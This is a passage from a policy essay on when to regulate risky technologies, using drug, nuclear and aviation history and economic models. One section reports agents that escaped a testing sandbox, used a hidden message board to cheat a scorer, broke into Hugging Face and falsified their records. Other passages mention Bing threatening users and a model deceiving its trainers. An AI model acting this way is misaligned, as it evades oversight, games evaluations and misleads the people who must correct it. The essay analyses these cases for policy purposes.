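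Relying on accidents also raises a moral problem. Vredenburgh points out that if a regulator kept safety rules loose in the hope that an accident would build support for a ban, it would be using the victims as a means of protecting other people. A regulator who did not want an accident would try to prevent one, and the world would then depend on luck for an accident serious enough to cause a ban but not serious enough to be the catastrophe the ban was meant to prevent.

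### Reassurance and panic

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has suggested that accidents may work like a vaccine, because people who survive one become less worried about the next. This fits the experiments in which people took more risk after near misses, and the public's reaction in 2023 to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney and threatened some of its users. In the passage quoted under Elmore's essay, Branwen notes that people found the threats funny because the chatbot plainly could not carry them out. Any AI system too weak to do real harm is likely to look clumsy when it tries.

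Experts can weaken a warning too. Elmore recalls that AI safety researchers once agreed that a model deceiving its trainers would be a reason to stop development. When researchers found Claude doing something like this in an experiment, they argued about whether it was the behaviour they had feared. Some of that caution was surely right, because a model's behaviour in an artificial test may reveal little about what it would do elsewhere. But the public heard experts disagreeing and then got used to the idea that chatbots lie.

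The opposite worry is that an accident would frighten people without helping them understand the problem. Frightened governments might impose strict rules on the most careful companies while reckless ones in other countries catch up, or decide to build the most powerful systems themselves. One pessimist, who called the numbers very unreliable, estimated that an accident decades before human-level AI would have an 85 percent chance of making no major difference to humanity's prospects, a 12 percent chance of making them much worse and a 3 percent chance of making them much better.

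Yudkowsky and Soares use the Iraq war as an example of a misdirected response. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had almost nothing to do with the attacks. Some American officials had wanted to overthrow it for years, and the attacks gave them the opportunity. Yudkowsky and Soares also see some hope in this, because politicians who had prepared a ban on superintelligence could use a fairly small AI disaster to pass it. But other people will have plans ready too, and an accident may help whichever group is best organised, even if its plan has little to do with what caused the accident.

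### Thalidomide and Three Mile Island

The thalidomide disaster is one of the best examples of an accident that led to a broad rule. The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling the drug as a sedative in 1957, and many women took it for morning sickness. By the time the company withdrew it in November 1961, it had caused severe malformations in roughly 10,000 children worldwide.

The United States mostly avoided the harm caused by thalidomide. Under the law at the time, a new drug could go on sale after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found fault with the application. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer who received the thalidomide application in September 1960, kept sending it back for better evidence that the drug was safe. Meanwhile, the manufacturer gave the drug to more than 1,000 American doctors to try on patients, and the FDA later counted 17 affected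 children in the country.

Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, mainly over high prices, but his bill was making little progress. In July 1962 *The Washington Post* told Kelsey's story. President Kennedy signed a version of the bill that October. It required companies to prove with well-controlled studies that a new drug worked, and they could no longer sell one until the FDA approved it. They also generally had to obtain consent from trial participants.

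Congress responded to thalidomide with a law that went well beyond the original harm. It required drugs to be effective, which would not have stopped thalidomide, an effective sedative. Kefauver's bill had contained this requirement before the scandal, and the scandal won it the votes to pass. Congress dropped the price controls that had been Kefauver's main interest. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the law had more than halved the number of new drugs reaching the market each year, and that patients had lost more than they gained. Other economists disputed this, partly because the number had already been falling.

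The Three Mile Island accident counts against the idea that surviving an accident always reassures people. On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. Operators misread the situation and reduced the emergency cooling, and about half the reactor's core melted. People nearby received, on average, less radiation than they would from a chest X-ray. AI Impacts describes the harm as too small to measure, yet no new American nuclear plant began construction for decades.

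The Three Mile Island accident was only one reason for the decline in nuclear plant construction. Regulators had been tightening safety rules for years, and companies had already cancelled many planned reactors because costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected. American utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 but only two in 1978. The public was also unusually ready to be frightened, because *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had opened in cinemas 12 days before the accident.

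Part of the response to the Three Mile Island accident dealt with what had gone wrong. Regulators required better training for operators, and the industry set up an institute to inspect its plants. But building fewer nuclear plants meant burning more coal, which also kills people. The economist Edson Severnini studied two nuclear plants in the Tennessee Valley that shut in 1985, after regulators stepped up inspections following the accident. Coal plants replaced nearly all the lost electricity, and babies born where pollution rose most weighed less than before.

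The different remedies may explain why one response worked better than the other. After 1962, companies could still sell any drug that passed the tests, so patients kept most of the benefits. A utility had no similar way to satisfy people who did not want any reactor near them. But two cases can't establish this, and people remember both accidents partly because the responses were so large, while accidents that changed nothing are easier to forget.

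### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Agents based on those models escaped a testing environment meant to be isolated and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI announced this on 21 July. The direct harm seems to have been small. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets and that no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications were affected, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

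METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, investigated with help from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that three researchers worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. One of them, Greenblatt (2026), summarised the findings under the same title. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be separate used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat on the test, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Of the two models involved, an unreleased one did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5 percent of the activity.

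The agents' motives surprised the investigators. Another investigator, Ajeya Cotra, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that she had assumed the agents wanted to steal the test answers. The agents already had a way to get the answers, but they thought the automatic scorer would disqualify them for cheating. Most of those that joined the attack wanted to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. Some gave up on their own tasks to collect information for the others.

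The agents also tried to falsify the records of what they had done. Investigators studied roughly 1,300 transcripts and found false entries in more than 7 percent of them. The entries they found were obvious tests, and the agents seldom seemed to be trying to deceive people, but the same techniques could have misled a human reader. OpenAI did not pay for the investigation, but its agreement with METR ruled out questions about the company's safeguards and the full extent of the break-in.

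Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on 27 June, and that the company failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their testing environments. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during tests but had publicly disclosed only 27. If that is right, dozens of smaller failures did not lead the company to fix the problem before agents attacked somebody else.

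Within weeks of the break-in, OpenAI slowed the growth of its training and paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. In mid-August it was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, according to Virtualization Review's *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach, Adds New Safeguards* (2026). It also expanded its use of AI models to monitor other models during training and testing. OpenAI expected the new controls to increase the computing needed for some parts of training by an average of 20 percent, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

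It is unclear how much of this was due to the break-in. OpenAI told reporters that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction" to it, although the break-in had shown how urgent they were. The company also had early evidence from forecasts and tests that Astra, a model then in development, might reach the highest level of cybersecurity risk in OpenAI's safety framework, so the precautions may have been partly meant to prepare for that risk.

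People have drawn different lessons from the break-in. One reader of Cotra's essay wondered why OpenAI had not run the tests on computers without internet access. On that view, the incident was mainly a failure of ordinary security, and better isolation would solve much of the problem. OpenAI plans to strengthen its network protections and also change how it trains models and checks their behaviour. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* argues that the company still treats the problem as mostly routine.

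Cotra thinks the break-in revealed a much worse problem than bad security. Better isolation would not remove the agents' willingness to cheat together and cover it up. Six months earlier, a typical publicly known case of AI cheating was a single agent altering a test or looking up the answers. Cotra felt that the July incident was more than halfway from there to a full AI takeover, and expected that within about another six months agents would be able to run a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company. Later agents might also hide their actions better, so this could be the last clear warning. These estimates are personal judgements, and the rest of the way might be much harder than the first half.

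Finding out why the agents behaved this way would help settle the disagreement. METR has called for independent investigations of root causes, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Researchers would need to run the models themselves, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. In the most thorough version, they would remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changed. This would bring AI companies closer to the kind of investigation NASA carried out after the Apollo 1 fire.

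### Official action and public opinion

American states responded to the break-in before Congress or any court did. In August, Pennsylvania joined a coalition of 15 states that demanded more transparency from OpenAI (City & State PA, 2026). California opened an investigation in September and sued OpenAI on 16 November. Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026). OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appeared to single it out for a challenge that every major AI company had identified, and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since July.

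In the lawsuit, Bonta tries to generalise from the break-in to larger dangers. He argues that OpenAI is a "public nuisance" because its practices could put critical infrastructure and the public at risk, and wants a judge to order the company to change them, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. Such an order could matter far more than the fines. California is asking for $2,500 from each of the two defendants for every violation of its unfair competition law. If a court counted each of 80 incidents once against each defendant, the total would be only $400,000, though it could be much higher if the court counted every customer misled. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations.

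Four months is quick for a lawsuit of this kind, but it may be slow compared with the pace of AI development. If Cotra's six-month forecast is right, agents will be able to run a hidden operation inside an AI company by about the end of February 2027. A contested case is unlikely to finish by then. The White House also agreed on voluntary commitments with AI companies in September 2026, but the timing alone does not show that the break-in led to them.

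Polls provide little evidence that the break-in changed public opinion. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 53 percent of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. About 73 percent were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But more of them worried about people using AI to harm humanity (52 percent) than about AI agents doing so on their own (33 percent), even though the summer's most prominent AI incident involved agents acting on their own.

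Other surveys are harder to interpret. In May, 71 percent of Americans told YouGov that AI was progressing too quickly, according to Çelebi's *Poll shows 71% of Americans think AI is progressing too quickly* (2026). In an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, 64 percent said it was developing too fast, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). The lower figure does not necessarily mean that opinion softened, because the two organisations survey people differently. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively poll finds* reports that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31 to nearly 40 percent over the past year. But opposition to AI was already growing in May because of worries about jobs, electricity prices and the environment, according to Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026).

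A real change could also be too small for these polls to detect. Even if a pollster asks the same question before and after an event, two samples of 1,200 people cannot reliably show a shift of less than about 4 percentage points. A question about daily life might also miss a change in how people think about losing control of AI.

The break-in met some of the eight conditions well. It was sudden, and it surprised even the specialists who investigated it. OpenAI announced that its models were responsible, so hardly anyone could doubt that AI was involved. But the break-in was not visceral, because it did not cut off anyone's electricity or fuel, and most Americans had probably never used Hugging Face.

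Campaigners may still be able to use the break-in to explain larger risks. The research firm Engagious tested messages about AI on groups of conservative and liberal men and women in July and August. Its report, *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), recommends starting with familiar problems such as jobs and harm to children, then describing the break-in, and only then turning to future catastrophes. But the participants had agreed to listen to the whole argument, which few voters will do, and their reactions to a message do not show how they would vote.

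## When to regulate before harm appears

The lawsuits and safeguards that followed the Hugging Face break-in came after agents had attacked another company. A forward-looking rule has to come before the harm. Even where waiting for harm works badly, acting early may be no better, since the rule may block a useful technology over a danger that was never real. Much depends on whether people who waited would notice the harm in time and still be able to stop it.

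### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) describes what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it cheaply but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, jobs, investments and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. The book gives the example of a British royal commission in the early twentieth century, which thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

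Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve the problem. In the book, he advised preferring decisions that people can easily reverse and continuing to look for signs that a decision was wrong.

Gans describes how AI could become hard to change. Developers compete to beat established benchmarks, so they tend to concentrate on a few designs. If one of those designs proves harmful, it may already be too far ahead of the alternatives for switching to be practical. Something similar happened with nuclear power, where military needs shaped the early choice of reactors. Gans suggests that governments fund less popular designs so that a safer one is available if needed.

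### Learning from use

Some harms appear only when many people use a technology. Gans argues that delaying such a technology can be a mistake, because delay postpones both the benefits and learning about the harms. The argument mainly concerns harms such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks. Gans notes that fears of catastrophe are mostly about future systems.

In Gans's model, a planner decides how widely people use AI in each of two periods. Full use brings a benefit *b* per period. If the technology is harmful, full use also does damage *d* per period. Because *d* is larger than *b*, the planner would never allow full use of a technology known to be harmful. The planner initially thinks the technology is harmful with probability *μ*. A benefit in the second period counts *δ* times as much as the same benefit in the first. Full use in the first period is certain to reveal any harm.

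If people can stop using the technology, adopting it at once is worth

(*b* − *μd*) + *δ*(1 − *μ*)*b*

and if they can't stop, it is worth

(1 + *δ*)(*b* − *μd*)

Suppose *b* = 1, *d* = 3, *μ* = 0.4 and *δ* = 0.9. The first period brings a sure benefit of 1 and expected damage of 1.2, for an expected loss of 0.2. But there is a 60 percent chance that the technology proves harmless and people keep using it, which adds an expected gain worth 0.54. If it proves harmful, they stop. Adoption is therefore worth 0.34 overall, even though the planner expects it to do more harm than good at first.

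If people can't stop, they learn the truth but can't act on it. They expect to lose 0.2 in the first period and the equivalent of 0.18 in the second, so adoption is worth −0.38.

When adoption is reversible, it is worthwhile whenever *μ* is below (1 + *δ*)*b* / (*d* + *δb*), which is about 0.49 here. The January 2024 draft has *d* − *δb* in the denominator, which would raise the limit to about 0.90, but that is inconsistent with the draft's own payoff. At *μ* = 0.6, for example, the planner would lose 0.8 in the first period for an expected later gain of only 0.36. The error doesn't affect the general argument, and Gans reached the same overall conclusion in the version published in 2025.

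When adoption is irreversible, a partial launch can be a compromise for a planner who is only slightly pessimistic. In the model, if 30 percent of potential users adopt a harmful technology, there is a 30 percent chance of discovering the harm, and only those users are stuck with it. With the figures above, any launch, however small, would lose on average, so the planner should not launch. But if *μ* were 0.35, letting a little under half of potential users adopt would gain about 0.09 on average, while full adoption would lose about 0.1.

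### When use may not reveal the harm

Gans works out the case in which full use always exposes a harm within one period. Gans does not consider harms that might go unnoticed, but the calculation is easy to extend to them. Let *s* be the chance that people notice a real harm in the first period. If they don't notice it, they keep using the technology and suffer the harm again in the second. With the same figures, and assuming that people can stop, adoption is worth −0.38 + 0.72*s*.

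| Chance of noticing a real harm in the first period (*s*) | Value of adopting at once |
|---|---|
| 100% | +0.34 |
| 75% | +0.16 |
| 53% | 0 |
| 40% | −0.09 |
| 25% or less | −0.20 |

In the last row, a quiet first period is such weak evidence of safety that the planner should stop anyway.

Adoption is therefore worthwhile only if *s*, the chance that people notice the harm, is above 53 percent. People would almost certainly notice robotaxi collisions. For a harm like asbestos disease, which takes decades to appear, *s* would be close to zero, and the ability to stop would have little value because nobody would know there was a reason to stop. The chance is also low when harms are hard to trace to AI, because a planner who sees more misdiagnoses but blames overworked doctors has not noticed that AI is causing harm.

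The planner could also wait one period and test the technology, which Gans calls "lab learning". With these figures, waiting is worthwhile if the tests have more than a 25 percent chance of exposing a real harm. Waiting is better than immediate adoption unless using the technology is at least 28 percentage points more likely than testing to expose the harm. For example, if use would expose the harm 75 percent of the time, tests that exposed it 50 percent of the time would be slightly better, because nobody would suffer the first period's damage.

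Gans explains where testing falls short, but does not rank the two methods in general. Tests work well when a product behaves the same way in the laboratory as in the world, as many drugs and building materials do, but less well when the harm depends on how people react. A new social media algorithm might seem harmless in a small trial and still change how people behave once everyone uses it. Some AI systems might also behave well in tests because they recognise that they are being tested. If neither tests nor use would reveal a harm in time, the planner can only compare the benefit with the expected damage, and should be very cautious if the damage would be permanent.

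### If knowledge comes with time

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, recommend much slower adoption than Gans does. In their model, people learn about the danger as time passes, even if few of them use the technology. Each sector of the economy can switch to a new technology whose productivity grows faster than the old one's. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and some of the sectors that adopted it will then be unable to switch back. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that schools might be one such sector, if they came to rely on AI and then found that it harmed learning.

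Acemoglu and Lensman give a numerical example with a 20 percent chance that a disaster is coming. If one is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. Half the sectors using the technology can't abandon it afterwards, and the damage is one to five times what each sector produces with it. By their formula, the probability that a disaster is coming falls from 20 percent to about 8 percent after 20 years without a disaster, and to about 3 percent after 40. The best policy is to start with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage and add others as confidence grows.

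In this model, full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology raises growth from 2 to 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 if it raises growth to 3.8 percent. Adoption should be slower in the second case because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and because faster growth makes distant benefits so large that a short delay sacrifices relatively little. In sectors where the damage would be small, society should instead adopt a more capable technology faster.

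These figures illustrate the model and are not forecasts. Real adoption is far faster, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within about two months of its launch. Acemoglu and Lensman think that private firms will adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage, and that regulators could help by barring the most dangerous uses until the risk looks low enough.

Acemoglu and Lensman defend their assumption about learning by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. They also accept that early use may teach people something, or may make a disaster more likely. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, adds that the case for speed is stronger if rival countries with worse values would not wait. A country that waited might then suffer much of the damage anyway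 while giving up the benefits.

These economists therefore disagree mostly about how people would discover the harm. Gans's assumption suits harms such as disruption to schools and workplaces, which are hard to reproduce in a laboratory. It suits loss of control less well, because years of ordinary use may reveal little about how a far more capable system would behave. The first clear evidence might come when nobody can reverse the decision.

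A pause would achieve little if nobody used it to learn, which is the main practical point of Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's work for general readers. A government that delayed a technology for two years without funding any tests would face almost the same decision at the end.

### Demanding evidence first

Many people think governments should regulate AI only once there is good evidence of harm. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to assess the risk of catastrophe and to be able to shut their models down. Some of California's members of Congress objected that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and wrote that the state's approach must be based on empirical evidence.

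Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that the available evidence is biased. Companies hold much of it and choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for instance, never published a report on what made its Bing chatbot threaten users. Some problems are also easier to measure than others. Researchers can quickly spot a model that insults an ethnic group, but finding subtle differences in how a model describes different groups takes more work. A danger without precedent also has no record of harm. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, its nine successful missions had helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings.

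Regulators who wait for evidence before requiring companies to disclose it may wait indefinitely. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a nutrition label is a process rule. They argue that ignorance about AI risks is a reason to adopt process rules soon, because these rules produce the missing evidence.

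Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence about AI with the delaying tactics of tobacco and fossil fuel companies. The comparison is a fair warning that companies can misuse such calls, but it doesn't show that people who make them today are wrong. They chose examples in which the danger turned out to be real, and people who asked for more evidence of a danger that turned out not to exist would have said much the same thing.

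The two sides disagree less than they may seem to. Casper and colleagues criticise an article by 17 researchers who favour evidence-based policy, partly because five of them had not disclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect. But those researchers asked for a high standard of evidence only for policies that commit a government heavily. A rule that makes developers keep records is cheap and easy to repeal, so it may need little evidence of danger, while a ban on training large models would need much more. Rules that require records or risk assessments still have drawbacks. A small company may struggle to pay for a risk assessment, and a large company's assessment may run to hundreds of reassuring pages but omit a danger that nobody anticipated.

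### The case against extraordinary measures

In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan list three features that make a government intervention extraordinary: it restricts an activity because of harm that has not yet happened, it burdens people who would not be directly responsible for the harm, and it bypasses the normal lawmaking process, for instance through an emergency order. The more of these features an intervention has, the stronger the justification they would require.

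California requires permits for driverless cars before they cause harm, but the state created this requirement through its normal process, and it binds the companies whose cars might crash. An emergency order forbidding anyone to publish a powerful AI model, so that criminals could not misuse it, would also apply before harm appears, but it would bypass the normal process and restrict publishers to prevent harm by other people.

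Kapoor and Narayanan mainly worry that strict controls on AI would have to keep growing. Controls on nuclear weapons have required inspectors, treaties, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. They work as well as they do partly because the weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no comparable bottleneck. Models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones, so a government that wanted to keep dangerous abilities out of reach would have to restrict downloadable models too. It might then have to license AI companies, and perhaps control what researchers could publish. Kapoor and Narayanan ask people who want extraordinary measures to say in advance where they would stop.

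They also describe an earlier case in which the American government went too far. Officials feared that encryption would help criminals hide their messages. The government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed that it should always have a way to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released an encryption program. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled back the restrictions, and encryption later made online banking and shopping possible.

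Some people would rather invest in resilience than restrict AI before harm appears. When viruses and worms spread across the early internet, governments did not restrict access to computers. Companies improved their software, released fixes faster and paid people who reported security flaws. Similarly, governments could reduce the danger of AI-assisted biological attacks by screening orders for synthetic DNA, which would help whether or not the attacker used AI.

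The argument for resilience is strong for misuse, where defenders can use the same tools as attackers. It is weaker for a permanent disaster, from which recovery is impossible. Resilience also requires spending money before harm arrives, which voters seldom reward. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the American government has done too little of this spending. They do not reject every early measure, and they regard voluntary testing before release as a modest step that could give defenders time to prepare.

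### How common false alarms are

The strongest practical objection to early rules is that many of the dangers they target will turn out not to exist. Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the European Environment Agency's second report on early warnings, examines how often this has happened. It covers 88 cases, collected from critics of regulation, researchers and other experts, in which somebody had claimed that a government overreacted to a health or environmental risk. A case counts as a false alarm only if a regulator acted and later evidence gave high confidence that the suspected risk did not exist.

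Only four cases qualified:

- In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize because it expected a crop disease to return.
- In 1976 the US government tried to vaccinate the whole population against swine flu.
- In 1977 the United States began requiring a cancer warning on the sweetener saccharin.
- American regulators were slow to allow the irradiation of food, which kills germs.

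Hansen and Tickner concluded that the risk was real in about a third of the 88 cases. In another third, scientists had not settled whether it was. The remaining cases included alarms that never led to regulation and precautions that would have created other dangers. They concluded that fear of false alarms is misplaced.

The count does not support such a confident conclusion. It is easier to show that a substance is dangerous than that it is safe, so a false alarm can remain undecided for decades. When Hansen and Tickner wrote, mobile phones were still on the undecided list because few people had used them for more than ten years. If every undecided case were a false alarm, the total would rise from 4 to about 33. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, also criticised how the researchers had identified real risks. For example, Cox objected that they treated regulators' deliberately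 pessimistic assumptions as true values, and so could have classified a nonexistent risk as real.

The definition of a regulatory false alarm also leaves out some harmful mistakes. Many British parents refused the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine after a small study in 1998 wrongly linked it to autism, and children lost protection. This doesn't count because no government restricted the vaccine. Rules that are far too strict for a real but small risk don't count either.

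The 88 cases are ones that somebody had complained about, drawn mostly from a few books and articles, so they can't show how often early rules respond to imaginary dangers. To find that out, researchers would have to start with a complete list of early rules and follow each one. The rest of the European Environment Agency's evidence has the opposite problem. The agency acknowledges that most of its case studies, including asbestos, are ones where people ignored early warnings that proved right.

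A sensible decision can also lead to a false alarm. In January 1976 a new flu virus infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and killed one of them. It resembled the virus behind the 1918 pandemic, and experts believed that a new strain had never appeared without causing a major epidemic. The vaccination programme had a budget of $135 million, while the 1968 pandemic had cost the country $3.9 billion. If vaccination could have prevented a loss that large, it would have been worth the money whenever the chance of a pandemic was above about 3.5 percent.

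The epidemic never came. About 40 million people had the vaccine, and it probably caused several hundred cases of Guillain–Barré syndrome, an occasionally fatal form of paralysis. One member of the advisory committee had suggested producing the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. Some other members thought it would then take too long to distribute, and the committee never properly discussed the idea. They may have been right, but storing the vaccine would have left the choice open, and injections can't be undone. Collingridge's advice to prefer reversible decisions therefore applies to precautions as well as to technologies.

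### The Red Flag Acts

Critics of early regulation often cite a British law of 1865 that required every self-propelled road vehicle to have a crew of three, one of whom had to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag. The law also limited speeds to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), an article in the *Washington University Law Review*, treats the law as a warning against regulating AI too heavily and too early.

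The law was partly a response to harm that had already happened. The vehicles of the time were steam engines that could weigh 14 tons, and members of Parliament mentioned fatal accidents. Commercial interests also played a part, since railway companies and operators of horse-drawn carriages had lobbied for strict limits on a competitor. At least one member of Parliament objected that an engine moving at two miles an hour would obstruct traffic more than one moving at ten.

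The law's worst fault was that it stayed in force while the technology changed. By the late 1880s German engineers had built much lighter cars with petrol engines, but the law treated a one-ton car like a 14-ton steam engine. Parliament did not raise the speed limit to 14 miles an hour or drop the requirement for a walking attendant until 1896. Commentators have blamed the law for the fact that Britain at first lagged behind France, Germany and the United States in making cars, but proving this is explicitly outside the article's scope. The petrol car was only about ten years old when Parliament relaxed the rules, and the countries that led may have had other advantages.

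An outdated rule can also become too weak. SB 1047 would have covered only models that used more than 10²⁶ computing operations in training and cost more than $100 million to train. Analysts expected the cost of that much computing to fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029. Developers could soon have trained models above the computing threshold for less than $100 million, and the law would not have covered them. The bill would have let a state agency change the computing threshold from 2027, but not lower the cost threshold.

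Both laws suggest that an early rule about a fast-changing technology should expire or come up for review after a few years. A regulator would then have to use what people had learned since to justify keeping it. But companies might put off expensive safety work if they expected the rule to lapse.

### Whether regulators judge risks any better

Officials read the same news as everyone else, so they may share the public's tendency to exaggerate some rare dangers and dismiss others.

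*Multi-Case Review of the Application of the Precautionary Principle* (Garnett and Parsons, 2017) examined how European Union institutions had applied precaution in 15 laws and court decisions. The review found that lawmakers did not consistently follow the European Commission's guidance that precautions should be proportionate, consistent with earlier measures and open to review as evidence improved. It also found that it was unclear how much uncertainty or danger justified acting. Courts did better, mainly because they required plausible evidence of a hazard. An earlier comparison of 100 risks found that Europe and the United States were both selective about precaution, and neither was consistently more cautious.

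Voters may reasonably want more protection from some dangers than from others, so inconsistent rules do not prove bias. But a regulator can make the wrong decision by misjudging the probability of harm by only ten percentage points, and few people would claim to know the probability of a serious AI disaster that precisely. Suppose the true probability is 0.4, with the other figures as used for Gans's model. If people could stop using the technology and the regulator thought the probability was 0.5, it would wrongly block the technology and society would lose a gain worth 0.34. If people could not stop and the regulator thought the probability was 0.3, it would wrongly allow the technology, with an expected loss of 0.38.

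Regulators need less precise estimates of a disaster's probability when the possible damage is enormous. If a disaster would do 1,000 times as much harm as the technology does good, and nobody could reverse it, the regulator needs to know only whether its probability is above 1 in 1,000. But somebody could then block almost any new technology by describing a sufficiently terrible outcome. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI Snake Oil* that estimates of the probability of a disaster from human-level AI are not meaningful, because there are no past cases to check them against. If they are right, neither regulators nor developers can show whether the probability is above or below 1 in 1,000.

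Developers have biases too, and they gain from going ahead, so leaving the decision to them does not avoid the problem. A regulator can at least collect evidence from every company and publish its reasoning. But a regulator's mistake affects the whole industry at once, while companies left to themselves will make different mistakes. This is another reason to prefer early rules that are easy to change. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026), for example, proposes letting the regulator require a limited trial before deciding on public release.

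### Anthropic's delay

A company can also act before harm appears. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first main stage of building a model, for its next system by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as writing that the company wanted time to make the model safer and protect it better from theft, and that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones.

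By contrast, Sam Altman said that the Hugging Face break-in had forced OpenAI to pause training in the summer, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic's decision is therefore some evidence that an AI company will delay training because of a danger it only foresees. But Anthropic may have been learning from a competitor's accident. The break-in had worried the whole industry, and *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) notes that pressure to slow down had grown in recent months as AI models appeared to evade human instructions.

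The six-week delay will probably have little effect on the overall pace of AI development, because other companies don't have to slow down too. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That may well be true for Anthropic, since six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead. This also helps explain why few companies would slow down alone.

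Anthropic had already said that an industry-wide pause would last only if the leading developers took part and could show that they had slowed down. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who doubted that the company genuinely wanted to slow down. The later six-week delay counts somewhat against his view, although it was short. Amodei still thinks stopping AI development altogether is neither feasible nor desirable.

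Laws could make companies slow down together. *How to pace the US frontier*, an essay by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggests that regulating inside the United States first, before any international agreement, may be good. Amodei has proposed that governments block the training or release of models above certain levels of capability unless safety has improved to match. Because such a law could stop a company before any harm had occurred, it would need better evidence than a rule about record-keeping. It would also depend on tests that can measure both capability and safety.

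Slowing down helps only if companies use the time well. In September, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards non-profit, told Fortune (2026) that earlier temporary slowdowns were a good first step. But he wanted changes of pace that outsiders could predict and verify, and thought companies still seemed to lack serious preventive controls. Amodei's proposals would partly address these concerns, because they include independent evaluators working inside AI companies with much the same access as employees.

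## Ways to learn without waiting for a disaster

Outside evaluators working in AI companies might find a dangerous fault before it hurts anyone. Other industries have spent decades developing ways to learn from small failures and trials, so they depend less on disasters. Aviation has probably done this best, but it has advantages that AI companies lack.

### Why pilots report their own mistakes

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a controller's clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but nobody had warned TWA's.

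The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a national system for reporting near misses in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to an agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports. Pilots, controllers and mechanics now send NASA accounts of what went wrong. NASA's analysts may phone for details, then remove everything that could identify the sender. They alert the FAA to urgent hazards and add the anonymous accounts to a public database. In return, the FAA waives fines and suspensions for unintentional violations that pilots report within ten days, unless they involve a crime or an accident. The system receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, which provide much more to learn from than rare crashes alone.

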